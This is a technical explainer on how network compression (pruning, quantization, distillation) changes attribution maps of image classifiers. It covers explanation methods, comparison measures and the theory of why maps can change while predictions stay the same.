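# How compressing or perturbing a neural network changes its post-hoc explanations

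## Attribution maps, network compression and the measures used to compare them

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output, produced afterwards by a separate procedure that doesn't change the model. For image classifiers, it is usually an attribution map, or saliency map, which scores how much each pixel or region contributed to the label. Compression means making a network smaller or more efficient to run while trying to keep its accuracy. Engineers often want both compression and explanations, because a device such as a self-driving car or a wearable health monitor may have to run its network on board, and someone may later need to find out why the network gave a particular answer.

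*Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2020) shows that compression can change a network's attribution map without changing its prediction. In one example, a network labels a photograph of a cat "cat" both before and after compression. The highest score in the attribution map falls on the cat before compression and outside the cat's outline afterwards. Someone who saw the second map might conclude that the network now relies on the background, which may or may not be true.

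### Attribution methods

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) define attribution formally in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. A network takes an input with $N$ parts, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$, and gives a score $S_c(x)$ to each class $c$. For one chosen class, usually the correct one, an attribution method assigns each part a number $R_i$, its contribution to $S_c(x)$. These numbers form the map when arranged in the shape of the picture. A positive number counts as evidence for the class and a negative number as evidence against it, although some methods drop the sign. The methods differ mainly in what they count as a "contribution", which the formal definition leaves open.

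The simplest method is the input gradient. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) scores each pixel $x_i$ by $|\partial S_c / \partial x_i|$, the absolute rate at which the class score $S_c$ changes with small changes in that pixel. This takes one backward pass through the network, the same operation used in training to work out how to adjust the weights.

Gradient times input keeps the sign of the derivative and multiplies it by the pixel's own value, $x_i \cdot \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, describe this as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a linear model that predicts a person's capital from two investments, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The gradients, which describe the effect of a small change in each investment,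 are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment looks far more important. But for someone who has put 1,000 into the first and 50 into the second, the products, which describe how much each investment adds to the total, are 1,050 and 500, and the order reverses.

Both methods use the network's slope at one point, and the slope can be zero where the input plainly matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU is the common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so $x$ gets no credit for an output of 1. Their alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input $x'$, such as an all-black picture, to the actual input:

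$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a reference of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to the output at the input minus the output at the reference. In practice, the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

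Grad-CAM works on regions instead of single pixels. A convolutional network passes a picture through layers of filters, and each filter produces a feature map, a small grid that records where in the picture the filter responded. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last convolutional layer, average the gradient of the class score over each feature map $A^k$ to obtain a weight $\alpha_k$, and add the weighted maps together:

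$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The ReLU keeps only the regions that support the class. In VGG16, which many of the compression studies use, the map is a coarse grid of 14 by 14 cells. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and distributes it backwards. Under the basic rule that Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, a neuron $k$ with relevance $R_k$ passes a share to each neuron $i$ that feeds into it, in proportion to that neuron's input:

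$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of the connection. The total stays the same from layer to layer until it reaches the pixels. For networks whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU, Shrikumar and colleagues proved that this rule gives the same result as gradient times input, provided the denominator includes the bias terms. The proof does not cover other redistribution rules.

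All the methods so far are deterministic, so the same network, input and settings give the same map every time. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) relies on random sampling and needs no access to the network's weights. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) divide a picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. They grey out a random selection of patches, record the network's output, and repeat this many times. They then fit a linear model to the results, giving more weight to samples that resemble the original picture, and use each patch's coefficient as its score. They describe the method as fairly robust to sampling noise because of this weighting. However, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrates sources of uncertainty in LIME explanations, including sampling, that users should not overlook.

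SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. The score of feature $i$ is the average change in the output when that feature joins a set $S$ of the others:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

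$F$ is the set of all features, and $f(S)$ is the network's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. An exact calculation requires evaluating $f$ on every subset of $F$. With 20 superpixels there are more than a million subsets, so in practice people use approximations. The best known, Kernel SHAP, fits a weighted linear regression to a sample of the subsets. It is exact only when the sample includes all of them (*A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values*, 2022).

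Two well-founded methods can disagree about the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs of 1 and 3 and a reference of zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley rule gives each input half. A comparison between two networks therefore has to use the same explainer with the same settings. Some explainers, such as LIME, also use random sampling, so two runs on an unchanged network will not match exactly. Comparisons that use them have to allow for this baseline variation, which is how much maps differ by chance alone.

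### Compression methods

Pruning removes weights from a network. *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (Han, Pool and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard procedure of training a network, removing every connection whose weight falls below a threshold, and retraining the connections that remain. Many studies repeat the last two steps. Park and colleagues, for example, removed 20% of the remaining weights in each round, then retrained for 30 passes through the training data. After 16 rounds, about 3% of the original weights were left.

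Unstructured pruning removes individual weights wherever they are small. It leaves large matrices that are mostly zeros, so it gives little speedup on ordinary hardware. Structured pruning removes whole filters or channels, so the remaining network is narrower and runs faster on standard chips.

Quantization stores each weight, and sometimes each activation, in fewer bits than the 32-bit floating-point numbers a network typically uses. An 8-bit integer (INT8) has 256 possible values and a 4-bit integer (INT4) has 16. If the weights of a layer lie between −1 and 1, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart in INT8 and 0.13 apart in INT4. Rounding to the nearest value then moves a weight by at most 0.004 in INT8 and 0.067 in INT4.

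There are two main ways to do this, and Nagel, Fournarakis and colleagues (2021) compare them in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*:

- Post-training quantization converts a finished network. It needs no retraining and no labelled data, although it often uses a small set of example inputs to choose the range of values. At 8 bits this is usually enough to keep accuracy close to that of the floating-point network.
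- Quantization-aware training continues to train the network with the rounding in place, so that the weights can adapt to it. It needs labelled data and far more computing time, but it works at lower bit widths.

Rounding is a staircase function, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the steps, where it does not exist. *Neural Network Quantization for Efficient Inference* (2021) explains that quantization-aware training therefore uses the straight-through estimator, which treats the rounding step as if it left the number unchanged. Gradient-based maps of a network with rounded activations need a similar substitute for the same reason.

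Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, train the student on the teacher's full set of class probabilities, softened by dividing the teacher's raw scores by a "temperature" $T$. Suppose the teacher's raw scores are 6 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for sofa. At $T=1$ the probabilities are 0.95, 0.05 and less than 0.01. At $T=3$ they are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which gives the student a clearer signal that, by the teacher's scores, this cat is more like a dog than like a sofa. The training objective is a weighted average of two terms, one for matching these soft probabilities and one for predicting the true label.

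Pruning is normally followed by fine-tuning, a short period of further training to recover lost accuracy. Park and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned networks at a hundredth of the original learning rate. Fine-tuning changes the surviving weights, and the usual training objective depends only on the network's outputs, so it doesn't penalize changes in the attribution map. Comparing maps from before pruning and after fine-tuning therefore measures the combined effect of removal and retraining. Post-training quantization involves no retraining, so the comparison measures only the effect of rounding. Distillation replaces the whole network. Park and colleagues' students started from random weights and had fewer channels in every layer, so no weight in the student corresponds to a particular weight in the teacher.

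Researchers can also apply these methods in sequence. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) gives the example of distilling first and then quantizing, and warns that the order matters. A study that reports the effect of "compression" on maps may have used any one of these methods or a sequence of them.

### Measures

Several measures compare two maps of the same input as lists of scores, $M$ and $M'$. Cosine similarity is $M \cdot M' / (\lVert M \rVert\,\lVert M' \rVert)$, which is 1 when the lists are proportional. Pearson correlation is the same calculation after subtracting each map's average. The subtraction makes a large difference for maps without negative scores, such as those of Grad-CAM. Two unrelated maps with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a Pearson correlation of about 0 but a cosine similarity of about 0.75, so a cosine similarity of 0.75 may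 be weak evidence that two maps agree.

Park and colleagues also report a normalized $\ell_2$ distance, the distance between the two maps after scaling each to length one. They include it to capture differences in intensity. But for any single image, this distance equals $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos}$, so it adds no information beyond the cosine.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from research on image quality. Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, use it in this form:

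$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu\mu' + C_1)(2\sigma_{MM'} + C_2)}{(\mu^2 + \mu'^2 + C_1)(\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 + C_2)}$$

The $\mu$ terms are the average scores of the two maps, the $\sigma^2$ terms are their variances, and $\sigma_{MM'}$ is their covariance. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. Unlike Pearson correlation, SSIM depends on the overall magnitude of the scores. If the second map is the first with every score doubled, the Pearson correlation is 1 and the SSIM is about 0.64.

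People often care only about which regions stand out. Top-K overlap keeps the highest-scoring K% of pixels in each map and computes the intersection over union (IoU) of the two sets, which is the number of pixels in both divided by the number in at least one. For a picture of 10,000 pixels and K = 20%, each map keeps 2,000. If the maps share 1,000 of these, the two sets cover 3,000 pixels together, and the IoU is 0.33. If the second map's pixels were chosen at random, about 400 of them would also be in the first map's set. The two sets would then cover about 3,600 pixels, for an IoU of about 0.11.

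An IoU of 0.33 at K = 20% means that the two maps share half their top pixels, and a value near 0.11 means no more agreement than chance. The chance level is $k/(2-k)$, where $k$ is the fraction kept, so it changes with K and results at different settings are not comparable. The true baseline may be somewhat higher, because attribution maps tend to be smooth and photographs tend to have their subject in the middle, where even the maps of two unrelated networks might overlap.

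Deletion and insertion curves test one map against one network. For the deletion curve, the tester removes parts of the image, starting with those the map scores highest, and records the network's confidence in the class after each step. If the map gives its highest scores to the parts the network relies on, confidence falls quickly and the area under the curve is small. For the insertion curve, the tester starts with a blurred or empty image and restores the parts in the same order until the image is complete, so a good map produces a large area. Rabbi and colleagues use blocks of 16 by 16 pixels over 50 steps, replace deleted blocks with black, and start insertion from a heavily blurred copy.

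Sundararajan and colleagues describe a weakness of these curves. A photograph with blacked-out patches is unlike anything in the training data, and the network's confidence may fall for that reason alone. The choice of black, grey or blur as a filler can then affect the result.

The remaining measures need a segmentation mask, which is a hand-drawn outline of the object. Point accuracy, also called the pointing game, counts a hit when a map's highest score lies inside the mask, and reports the proportion of maps that are hits. A randomly placed peak would score a hit with probability equal to the object's share of the picture, so large objects are easier to hit. Because only the highest-scoring pixel counts, a small shift near the object's edge can turn a hit into a miss, and the rest of the map can change a great deal without affecting the result.

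Other mask-based measures use more of the map. Park and colleagues use the scores to classify pixels as object or background and report the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2025) uses relevance mass accuracy and relevance rank accuracy. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the map's total score that lies inside the mask. Relevance rank accuracy takes as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the mask has pixels and is the fraction of them that fall inside the mask.

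### Similarity, faithfulness and localization

These measures assess three separate properties. Map similarity is how closely the maps of two networks agree on the same input, and it is measured by cosine similarity, Pearson correlation, SSIM and top-K overlap. Faithfulness is how well a map identifies the parts of the input that drive the output of the network it explains, which deletion and insertion curves are meant to test. Localization is how well a map falls on the object a human has marked, and it is measured by point accuracy and the other mask-based measures.

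In the cat example, the peak has moved, so similarity has probably fallen, and localization has fallen by definition. Park and colleagues read such cases as a sign that compressed networks focus on the wrong parts of the image. This reading assumes that the new map is faithful to the compressed network. A more direct check would be to delete the background region from the photograph and run the compressed network again.

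A compressed network's attribution map can differ from the original network's map and still be faithful. For example, a network may be able to recognise a cat from its face or its body, and a compressed version may rely more on the body. An accurate map of the compressed network should show this shift, which would make it less similar to the original map. Rabbi and colleagues found something similar in quantized networks, where some maps changed considerably but their deletion and insertion scores stayed close to those of the original maps.

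Conversely, an explainer that did little more than trace the outlines in a picture would give nearly the same map for any network. Similarity would be almost perfect, but the maps would contain no information about either network. If the pictures had one large object in the centre, the explainer might even score well on localization.

Good localization is not always desirable, because networks also use context. Sundararajan and colleagues show a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which integrated gradients also highlights the leaf. Scoring this map against a mask of the butterfly would count the leaf pixels as errors, although the leaf may well have helped the network classify the image. The same applies to text. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right 94% of the time on new examples. LIME showed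 that for one post the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. Human annotators would not have marked those words, so a comparison with their annotations would count the explanation's most useful finding as an error.

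## Theory: why a map can change when the prediction does not

A network's output and its attribution map both depend on the weights, but they respond differently when the weights change. Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the score that a network gives to one class, where $x$ is the input and $\theta$ is the list of all the weights. Compression replaces $\theta$ with $\theta+\delta$. If $\delta$ is small and $f$ is smooth, the score changes by about

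$$f(x;\theta+\delta)-f(x;\theta)\approx\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)\cdot\delta$$

The input gradient, which is the simplest attribution map, changes by about

$$\nabla_x f(x;\theta+\delta)-\nabla_x f(x;\theta)\approx\big[\nabla_\theta\nabla_x f(x;\theta)\big]\,\delta$$

The matrix in square brackets is the mixed derivative of $f$. Each entry is the rate at which the gradient for one input part (the row) changes with one weight (the column). A $\delta$ that leaves the score unchanged will usually still change the gradient.

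The linear model $f=\theta\cdot x$ is the clearest example of a map changing when the prediction does not. Changing the weights $\theta$ by $\delta$ changes the score by $\delta\cdot x$ and the gradient with respect to $x$ by $\delta$. Any nonzero $\delta$ orthogonal to $x$ therefore changes the gradient without changing the score.

Large networks have many such directions. Keeping one score fixed on one training example puts one condition on $\delta$, so a data set of 10,000 images with 20 class scores each would impose 200,000 conditions. Park and colleagues compressed a network with about 15 million weights. These conditions would still leave about 15 million independent directions in which its original weights could move without changing any of those scores to first order.

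Training and compression control a network's outputs on the data. *Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons* (2025), for example, defines a compressed layer's error as the expected squared difference between its outputs before and after compression, with no term for the input gradient. Park and colleagues blame this omission for the changes they saw in attribution maps.

The change in the map can still be small, because the gradient hardly moves when $\delta$ is tiny and the mixed derivative is moderate. This argument applies best to fine quantization, because rounding moves each weight by at most half a step, whereas pruning moves a weight all the way to zero. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) found that quantization disturbed a network's internal representations and outputs less than pruning did, although the comparison did not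 cover attribution maps. Distillation has no $\delta$, since the student's weights do not correspond to the teacher's.

### Duplicate features

Suppose that two input features are always equal in the data, $x_1=x_2$, and that a trained model computes $f=0.6x_1+0.5x_2$, which equals $1.1x_1$ on the data. Pruning removes the smaller weight, leaving $0.6x_1$. Fine-tuning then raises the remaining weight to 1.1, which restores the original outputs on the data. The input gradient, however, changes from $(0.6, 0.5)$ to $(1.1, 0)$, and the cosine similarity of the two maps is 0.77.

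Each map is accurate for its own network. Setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the original network's output by $0.5x_2$ but does not change the pruned network's output.

If training had happened to produce weights of 0.5 and 0.6 instead, pruning and fine-tuning would have given $(0, 1.1)$. The two pruned models make identical predictions on the data, but the cosine similarity of their maps is zero.

Whether SHAP scores change here depends on how the method treats a missing feature. If it fills in the missing feature independently of the other one, the scores follow the weights and change just as the gradient does. If it infers the missing feature from the known one, knowing one feature is as good as knowing both, so the two share the credit equally in both networks. The scores then stay the same after pruning, but they give $x_2$ half the credit even though the pruned network ignores it.

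Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a general result about rankings of correlated features. They consider a class of models in which, for any two features $j$ and $k$ from the same correlated group, some model scores $j$ above $k$ and another scores $k$ above $j$. No single ranking can then meet all of these conditions:

- It is faithful, meaning that it agrees with the order of the scores in whichever model it describes.
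- It is stable, meaning that it is the same for every model.
- It is complete, meaning that it puts one feature above the other in every pair.

The proof takes four lines. Suppose a ranking meets all the conditions. Because it is complete, it must order $j$ and $k$, so say it puts $j$ first. Because it is stable, it also puts $j$ first for the model that scores $k$ higher. But faithfulness requires $k$ to come first for that model, which is a contradiction. The proof was checked with Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

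The two pruned models above are an example of this. Any ranking that places one duplicate feature above the other will be wrong for one of the models. Reporting a tie avoids the contradiction but describes neither model exactly.

The theorem assumes that models with opposite rankings exist. Caraker and colleagues argue that such models exist whenever the data and the training procedure treat the two features alike, because each order then has a probability of one half. Their argument is partly informal, and it requires a type of model in which two inputs can swap roles. In a fully connected network, swapping the inputs' weights does this. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so two pixels generally cannot swap roles, and the argument applies less directly to image maps.

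### Identical labels with unrelated gradients

Gradients can differ between models with the same predictions even without duplicate features. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) prove in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* that two classifiers can assign the same label to every possible input and still have unrelated gradients almost everywhere.

Their Theorem 3.1 starts with any binary classifier $H(x)=\mathrm{sign}(h(x))$ and any unrelated function $g$ that is bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable. For every $\epsilon>0$, there is another classifier $\hat H(x)=\mathrm{sign}(\hat h(x))$ such that:

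1. $\hat H(x)=H(x)$ for every input $x$.
2. $\nabla\hat h(x)=\nabla g(x)$ at every input more than $\epsilon/2$ from the decision boundary, where the label changes.

The proof constructs $\hat h$ by sliding $g$ up or down. Away from the boundary,

$$\hat h(x)=\begin{cases}g(x)-\inf g+c & \text{if } H(x)=1\\ g(x)-\sup g-c & \text{if } H(x)=-1\end{cases}$$

where $c$ is a small positive constant. In the positive regions, $g$ minus its lowest value cannot be negative, so $\hat h$ is at least $c$. In the negative regions, $\hat h$ is at most $-c$ for the same reason. The labels therefore match. Adding a constant does not change a gradient, so $\hat h$ has the gradient of $g$.

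This leaves a jump at the boundary. To remove it, the proof multiplies the function by $2d(x)/\epsilon$ wherever the distance $d(x)$ to the boundary is less than $\epsilon/2$. The factor is positive, so it preserves the labels. It falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as $x$ approaches the boundary, so the function approaches zero from both sides.

For example, let $h=x_1$, $g=\sin x_2$ and $c=0.1$, so that the label depends only on whether $x_1$ is positive. Away from the boundary, $\hat h$ is $\sin x_2+1.1$ on the positive side and $\sin x_2-1.1$ on the negative side. Its gradient is $(0,\cos x_2)$, so a gradient map assigns all the attribution to $x_2$, which never affects the label. The map accurately describes small changes in the score $\hat h$, but it does not show what determines the label. Integrated gradients can reveal the role of $x_1$ if the reference input lies across the boundary. From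 $(-1,0)$ to $(1,0)$, the score rises from $-1.1$ to $1.1$, and the method attributes the whole rise to $x_1$.

Compressing $h$ would not produce this classifier. The theorem shows only that agreement on labels places almost no limit on the gradients. Black and colleagues also found large differences between ordinary networks retrained with new random seeds. On one credit data set, these networks shared on average fewer than two of their five most important features.

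Scores carry more information than labels. The classifiers $h$ and $\hat h$ always agree on the sign but give very different scores. Methods designed to preserve scores, such as distillation on the teacher's full set of probabilities and layer-by-layer matching of outputs, would therefore rule out $\hat h$. The theorem does not apply to networks whose scores agree.

### How far agreement on the data fixes the gradient

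If two networks give the same score throughout an open region, their gradients are also the same there. A gradient depends only on how the score varies within a small ball around a point, and an open region contains such a ball around each of its points. Two networks with different gradients at $x$ must therefore give different scores at some inputs very close to $x$.

Compressed networks rarely match the original's scores exactly, and approximate agreement constrains the gradient less than exact agreement does. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) add a small, rapidly oscillating term, $\epsilon\sin(mx)$, to a network's loss. The loss changes by at most $\epsilon$, but its gradient can change by as much as $m\epsilon$ in each coordinate. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $m=10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001,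 while each coordinate of the gradient can change by up to 10.

The ripple has this effect because it bends very sharply. Suppose instead that the difference between two networks' scores is at most $\epsilon$ along a line through $x$, and that its second derivative along the line is at most $K$. A Taylor expansion on either side of $x$ then limits the difference in slope to

$$\frac{\epsilon}{h}+\frac{Kh}{2}$$

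for any distance $h$ over which the agreement holds. The best choice is $h=\sqrt{2\epsilon/K}$, which gives a limit of $\sqrt{2\epsilon K}$. If the scores agree to within 0.01 and $K$ is 2, the slopes differ by at most 0.2, provided the agreement extends at least 0.1 in both directions. Close agreement in the scores thus does constrain the gradient, but only for networks without sharp bends and only in directions along which the scores agree.

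Data covers only a few of the directions in which an input can change. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) trained a generator with ten adjustable numbers and used it to produce 32 by 32 pixel images of handwritten digits. Each image has 1,024 pixels, but it can change slightly in only ten independent directions and remain an image that the generator could produce. These directions span the tangent space of the data. If two networks agreed on every image that the generator could produce, their gradients would have to match only within the tangent space and could differ in the other 1,014 directions.

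Bordt and colleagues then measured how much of a trained classifier's gradient lies in the tangent space, as a fraction of the gradient's length. A random vector would score about 0.1. The average was 0.31 for an ordinary network with more than 99% accuracy, and 0.68 for a network with adversarial training, which includes images with small changes designed to cause errors.

These figures suggest how far two maps could diverge. If two networks have gradients of equal length that match inside the tangent space and are unrelated outside it, their cosine similarity would be about $0.31^2$, or 0.10, for ordinary networks and $0.68^2$, or 0.46, for adversarially trained ones. The gradients of pruned and quantized networks should normally be much more similar to the original's, because these networks inherit its weights and therefore much of its behaviour away from the data, whereas a distilled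 student inherits neither.

Bordt and colleagues prove that even a classifier that makes no errors can have a gradient that lies inside the tangent space for more than 49% of inputs and at right angles to it for another 49%. In their experiments on digits, the fraction of the gradient in the tangent space rose rapidly early in training, then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely.

The same difficulty affects explainers that also evaluate the network at other inputs, because many of those inputs are unnatural. LIME greys out patches of the image, and integrated gradients with a black reference uses a series of darkened copies of it. Two networks that agree on every photograph can still differ on these inputs.

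Some explainers can even give different maps for networks that compute the same function, and so agree on every input. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) makes this point about Guided Backprop, a version of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. Grad-CAM can also do this, because it depends on internal feature maps as well as on outputs. Suppose a network averages each of its final feature maps over all positions before it computes the class scores. Flipping those maps from left to right would not change the output for any image, but it would mirror the Grad-CAM map.

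### Adding a function to every class score

Most classifiers turn their raw class scores, or logits, into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i(x)=\frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding the same function $g(x)$, whatever it is, to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels. The probabilities and the training loss stay the same for every input, but the gradient of each logit changes by $\nabla g(x)$.

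Suppose someone adds ten times the brightness of the top left pixel to the scores (logits) for cat, dog and sofa. The probabilities do not change, but a gradient map of the cat logit gives that pixel an extra 10. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows this effect using Grad-CAM on VGG19, an image classifier, with a photograph of a soccer ball. After the alteration, the map based on logits highlights the upper left corner, while the map based on probabilities stays the same.

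That alteration was deliberate, but pruning or rounding could introduce a smaller shift by accident. Fine-tuning with the usual loss would not correct it, because the loss is the same with or without the shift. Distillation on softened probabilities has the same problem, because a student could match its teacher's probabilities perfectly, at any temperature, and still have different logit gradients. Matching the logits instead would avoid this. The problem also does not arise in networks that apply a separate sigmoid to each class score, as many do when a picture can have several labels, because each probability then determines its logit.

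Explaining a difference between logits, such as the score for cat minus the score for dog, also avoids the problem because the added function cancels. Explaining the log-probability works too, but when the network is very confident, the gradients are close to zero and small random effects of training can dominate the map, as Srinivas and Fleuret describe for gradients of the loss.

### Kinks and curvature

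The first-order formulas assume that $f$ is smooth, but a ReLU has a kink at zero. Consider the function

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+\mathrm{ReLU}(8x_2-4)$$

at the input $(1, 0.51)$. The ReLU receives 0.08, so it is just above its kink, and the output is 1.08. Now suppose that quantization rounds the 8 to 7.8 and leaves everything else alone. The ReLU receives −0.022 and returns zero, and the output is 1.00. A change of 2.5% in one weight has lowered the output by about 7%.

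The effect on the map depends on the explainer:

| Explainer | Before rounding | After rounding | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | (1, 8) | (1, 0) | 0.12 |
| Gradient times input | (1, 4.08) | (1, 0) | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | (1, 0.08) | (1, 0) | 0.997 |

Integrated gradients barely change because they average over the path from zero to the input. The ReLU is off for the first 98% of that path, so its steep slope contributes only 0.08 to the total. The input gradient is measured only at the end of the path, where the slope is 8 before rounding and 0 afterwards. Averaging does not help with duplicate features, because that function is linear and its gradient is the same all along the path. The integrated gradients at $(1,1)$ therefore also go from $(0.6, 0.5)$ to $(1.1, 0)$.

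Few inputs to this small function are this sensitive. Rounding moves the kink from $x_2=0.5$ to about 0.513, and only inputs between those values lose the slope of 8. If $x_2$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, that is about 1.3% of inputs. But a deep network may have many thousands of ReLUs, and a typical image will be close to the kinks of some of them. How much the map changes depends on how many ReLUs switch on or off and how much each contributes to the gradient.

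Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, analyse what limits changes in explanations when a company retrains its model on updated data. Retraining can invalidate an explanation that a customer has already received. For example, someone denied a loan because of a low salary might work to earn more, then find that the new model gives more weight to credit history.

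Their central inequality uses the mixed derivative. For two sets of weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\lVert\nabla_x f(x;\theta_1)-\nabla_x f(x;\theta_2)\rVert\le\mathcal{L}\,\lVert\theta_2-\theta_1\rVert$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the average size of the mixed derivative over the inputs and over all the weights on the straight line from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$. For a network with one hidden layer, a smooth activation function and normally distributed inputs, they show that $\mathcal{L}$ is at most

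$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\theta\rVert+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\,\phi(\theta)$$

Here $\beta$ bounds the curvature of the activation function, and $\phi$ is the path norm, which combines the strengths of all paths from input to output. Small weights and low curvature therefore keep the gradient stable.

They also bound the distance between the weights before and after fine-tuning on shifted data:

$$\lVert\theta_2-\theta_1\rVert\le\sqrt{\frac{\mathcal{L}_x\,d}{\gamma}}+C$$

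Here, $d$ is the distance between the old and new data, $\mathcal{L}_x$ measures how sensitive the first model is to its inputs, $C$ is a constant that should be small, and $\gamma$ is the strength of weight decay, a training penalty on the squared size of the weights. Stronger weight decay brings the two solutions closer together. The proof assumes that the loss is locally quadratic and that training finds a unique minimum, neither of which is generally true of neural networks.

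The gradient inequality holds regardless of why the weights changed, so it also covers pruning and quantization as long as the network is smooth. For a given number of pruned weights, removing those with the smallest magnitude minimizes $\lVert\theta_2-\theta_1\rVert$ before fine-tuning and so gives the tightest bound.

The mixed derivative gives a reliable estimate of the gradient's change only if the network is smooth. In the rounding example the mixed derivative is 1, so a weight change of 0.2 should change the gradient by 0.2, but crossing the ReLU's kink changes it by 8. Replacing the ReLU with softplus, a rounded version of it, removes the jump. With $\beta=5$, the gradient at the same input goes from about $(1, 4.8)$ to $(1, 3.7)$, and the cosine similarity between the gradients before and after the weight change is 0.998, compared with 0.12 for the ReLU.

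The bound involving weight decay applies to changes in the data, not to pruning. With duplicate features, any two weights that add up to 1.1 fit the data equally well. A little weight decay selects 0.55 for each, which has the smallest sum of squares, and retraining would give the same weights every time. But pruning one of the two and fine-tuning the other still gives a map of $(1.1, 0)$ or $(0, 1.1)$. Its cosine similarity with the original map is 0.71, slightly lower than without weight decay.

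Meyer and colleagues tested their predictions on tabular data, using networks with five layers of 50 units. One task was to predict whether a country's life expectancy is above the global median. They trained a network on data from before 2012, then either fine-tuned it or retrained it on the full data set. In the fine-tuning tests, the average change in the gradient fell from 0.122 with ReLU to 0.070 with softplus at $\beta=5$. In the retraining tests, it fell from 0.295 without weight decay to 0.150 with a decay of 0.001 and 0.003 with a decay of 0.01.

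The last figure may exaggerate the benefit. Strong weight decay tends to shrink the gradients, and the distance between two short vectors is small even if they point in different directions. However, lower curvature and stronger weight decay also improved agreement on the top five features and their signs, a measure that does not depend on gradient length.

The distance between the weights only loosely predicted how much the map changed. With ReLU and a decay of 0.001, retraining moved the weights more than twice as far as fine-tuning (3.50 against 1.53), but changed the gradients only about a quarter more (0.150 against 0.122). This is compatible with the theory, which gives upper limits on the change. Meyer and colleagues describe their conditions as sufficient but not necessary for stable explanations, and they intend the bounds to predict which training choices help, not to estimate how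 large a change will be.

### The shortcut conjecture

In the explanations so far, the training objective allows a map to change. Park and colleagues suggest that compression causes the change. In their view, a smaller network lacks the capacity to reach decisions in its usual way, so it relies on shortcuts and hints that people cannot make sense of, and the distorted maps reflect this.

This is a conjecture that they offer in their introduction to explain their results, but their experiments do not test it. They did find that the maps of compressed networks matched the outlines of objects less well, as one would expect if those networks relied on shortcuts. But the maps could also change without any shortcut, either because the network dropped some of several redundant cues, as in the duplicate-feature example, or because the explainer was less faithful.

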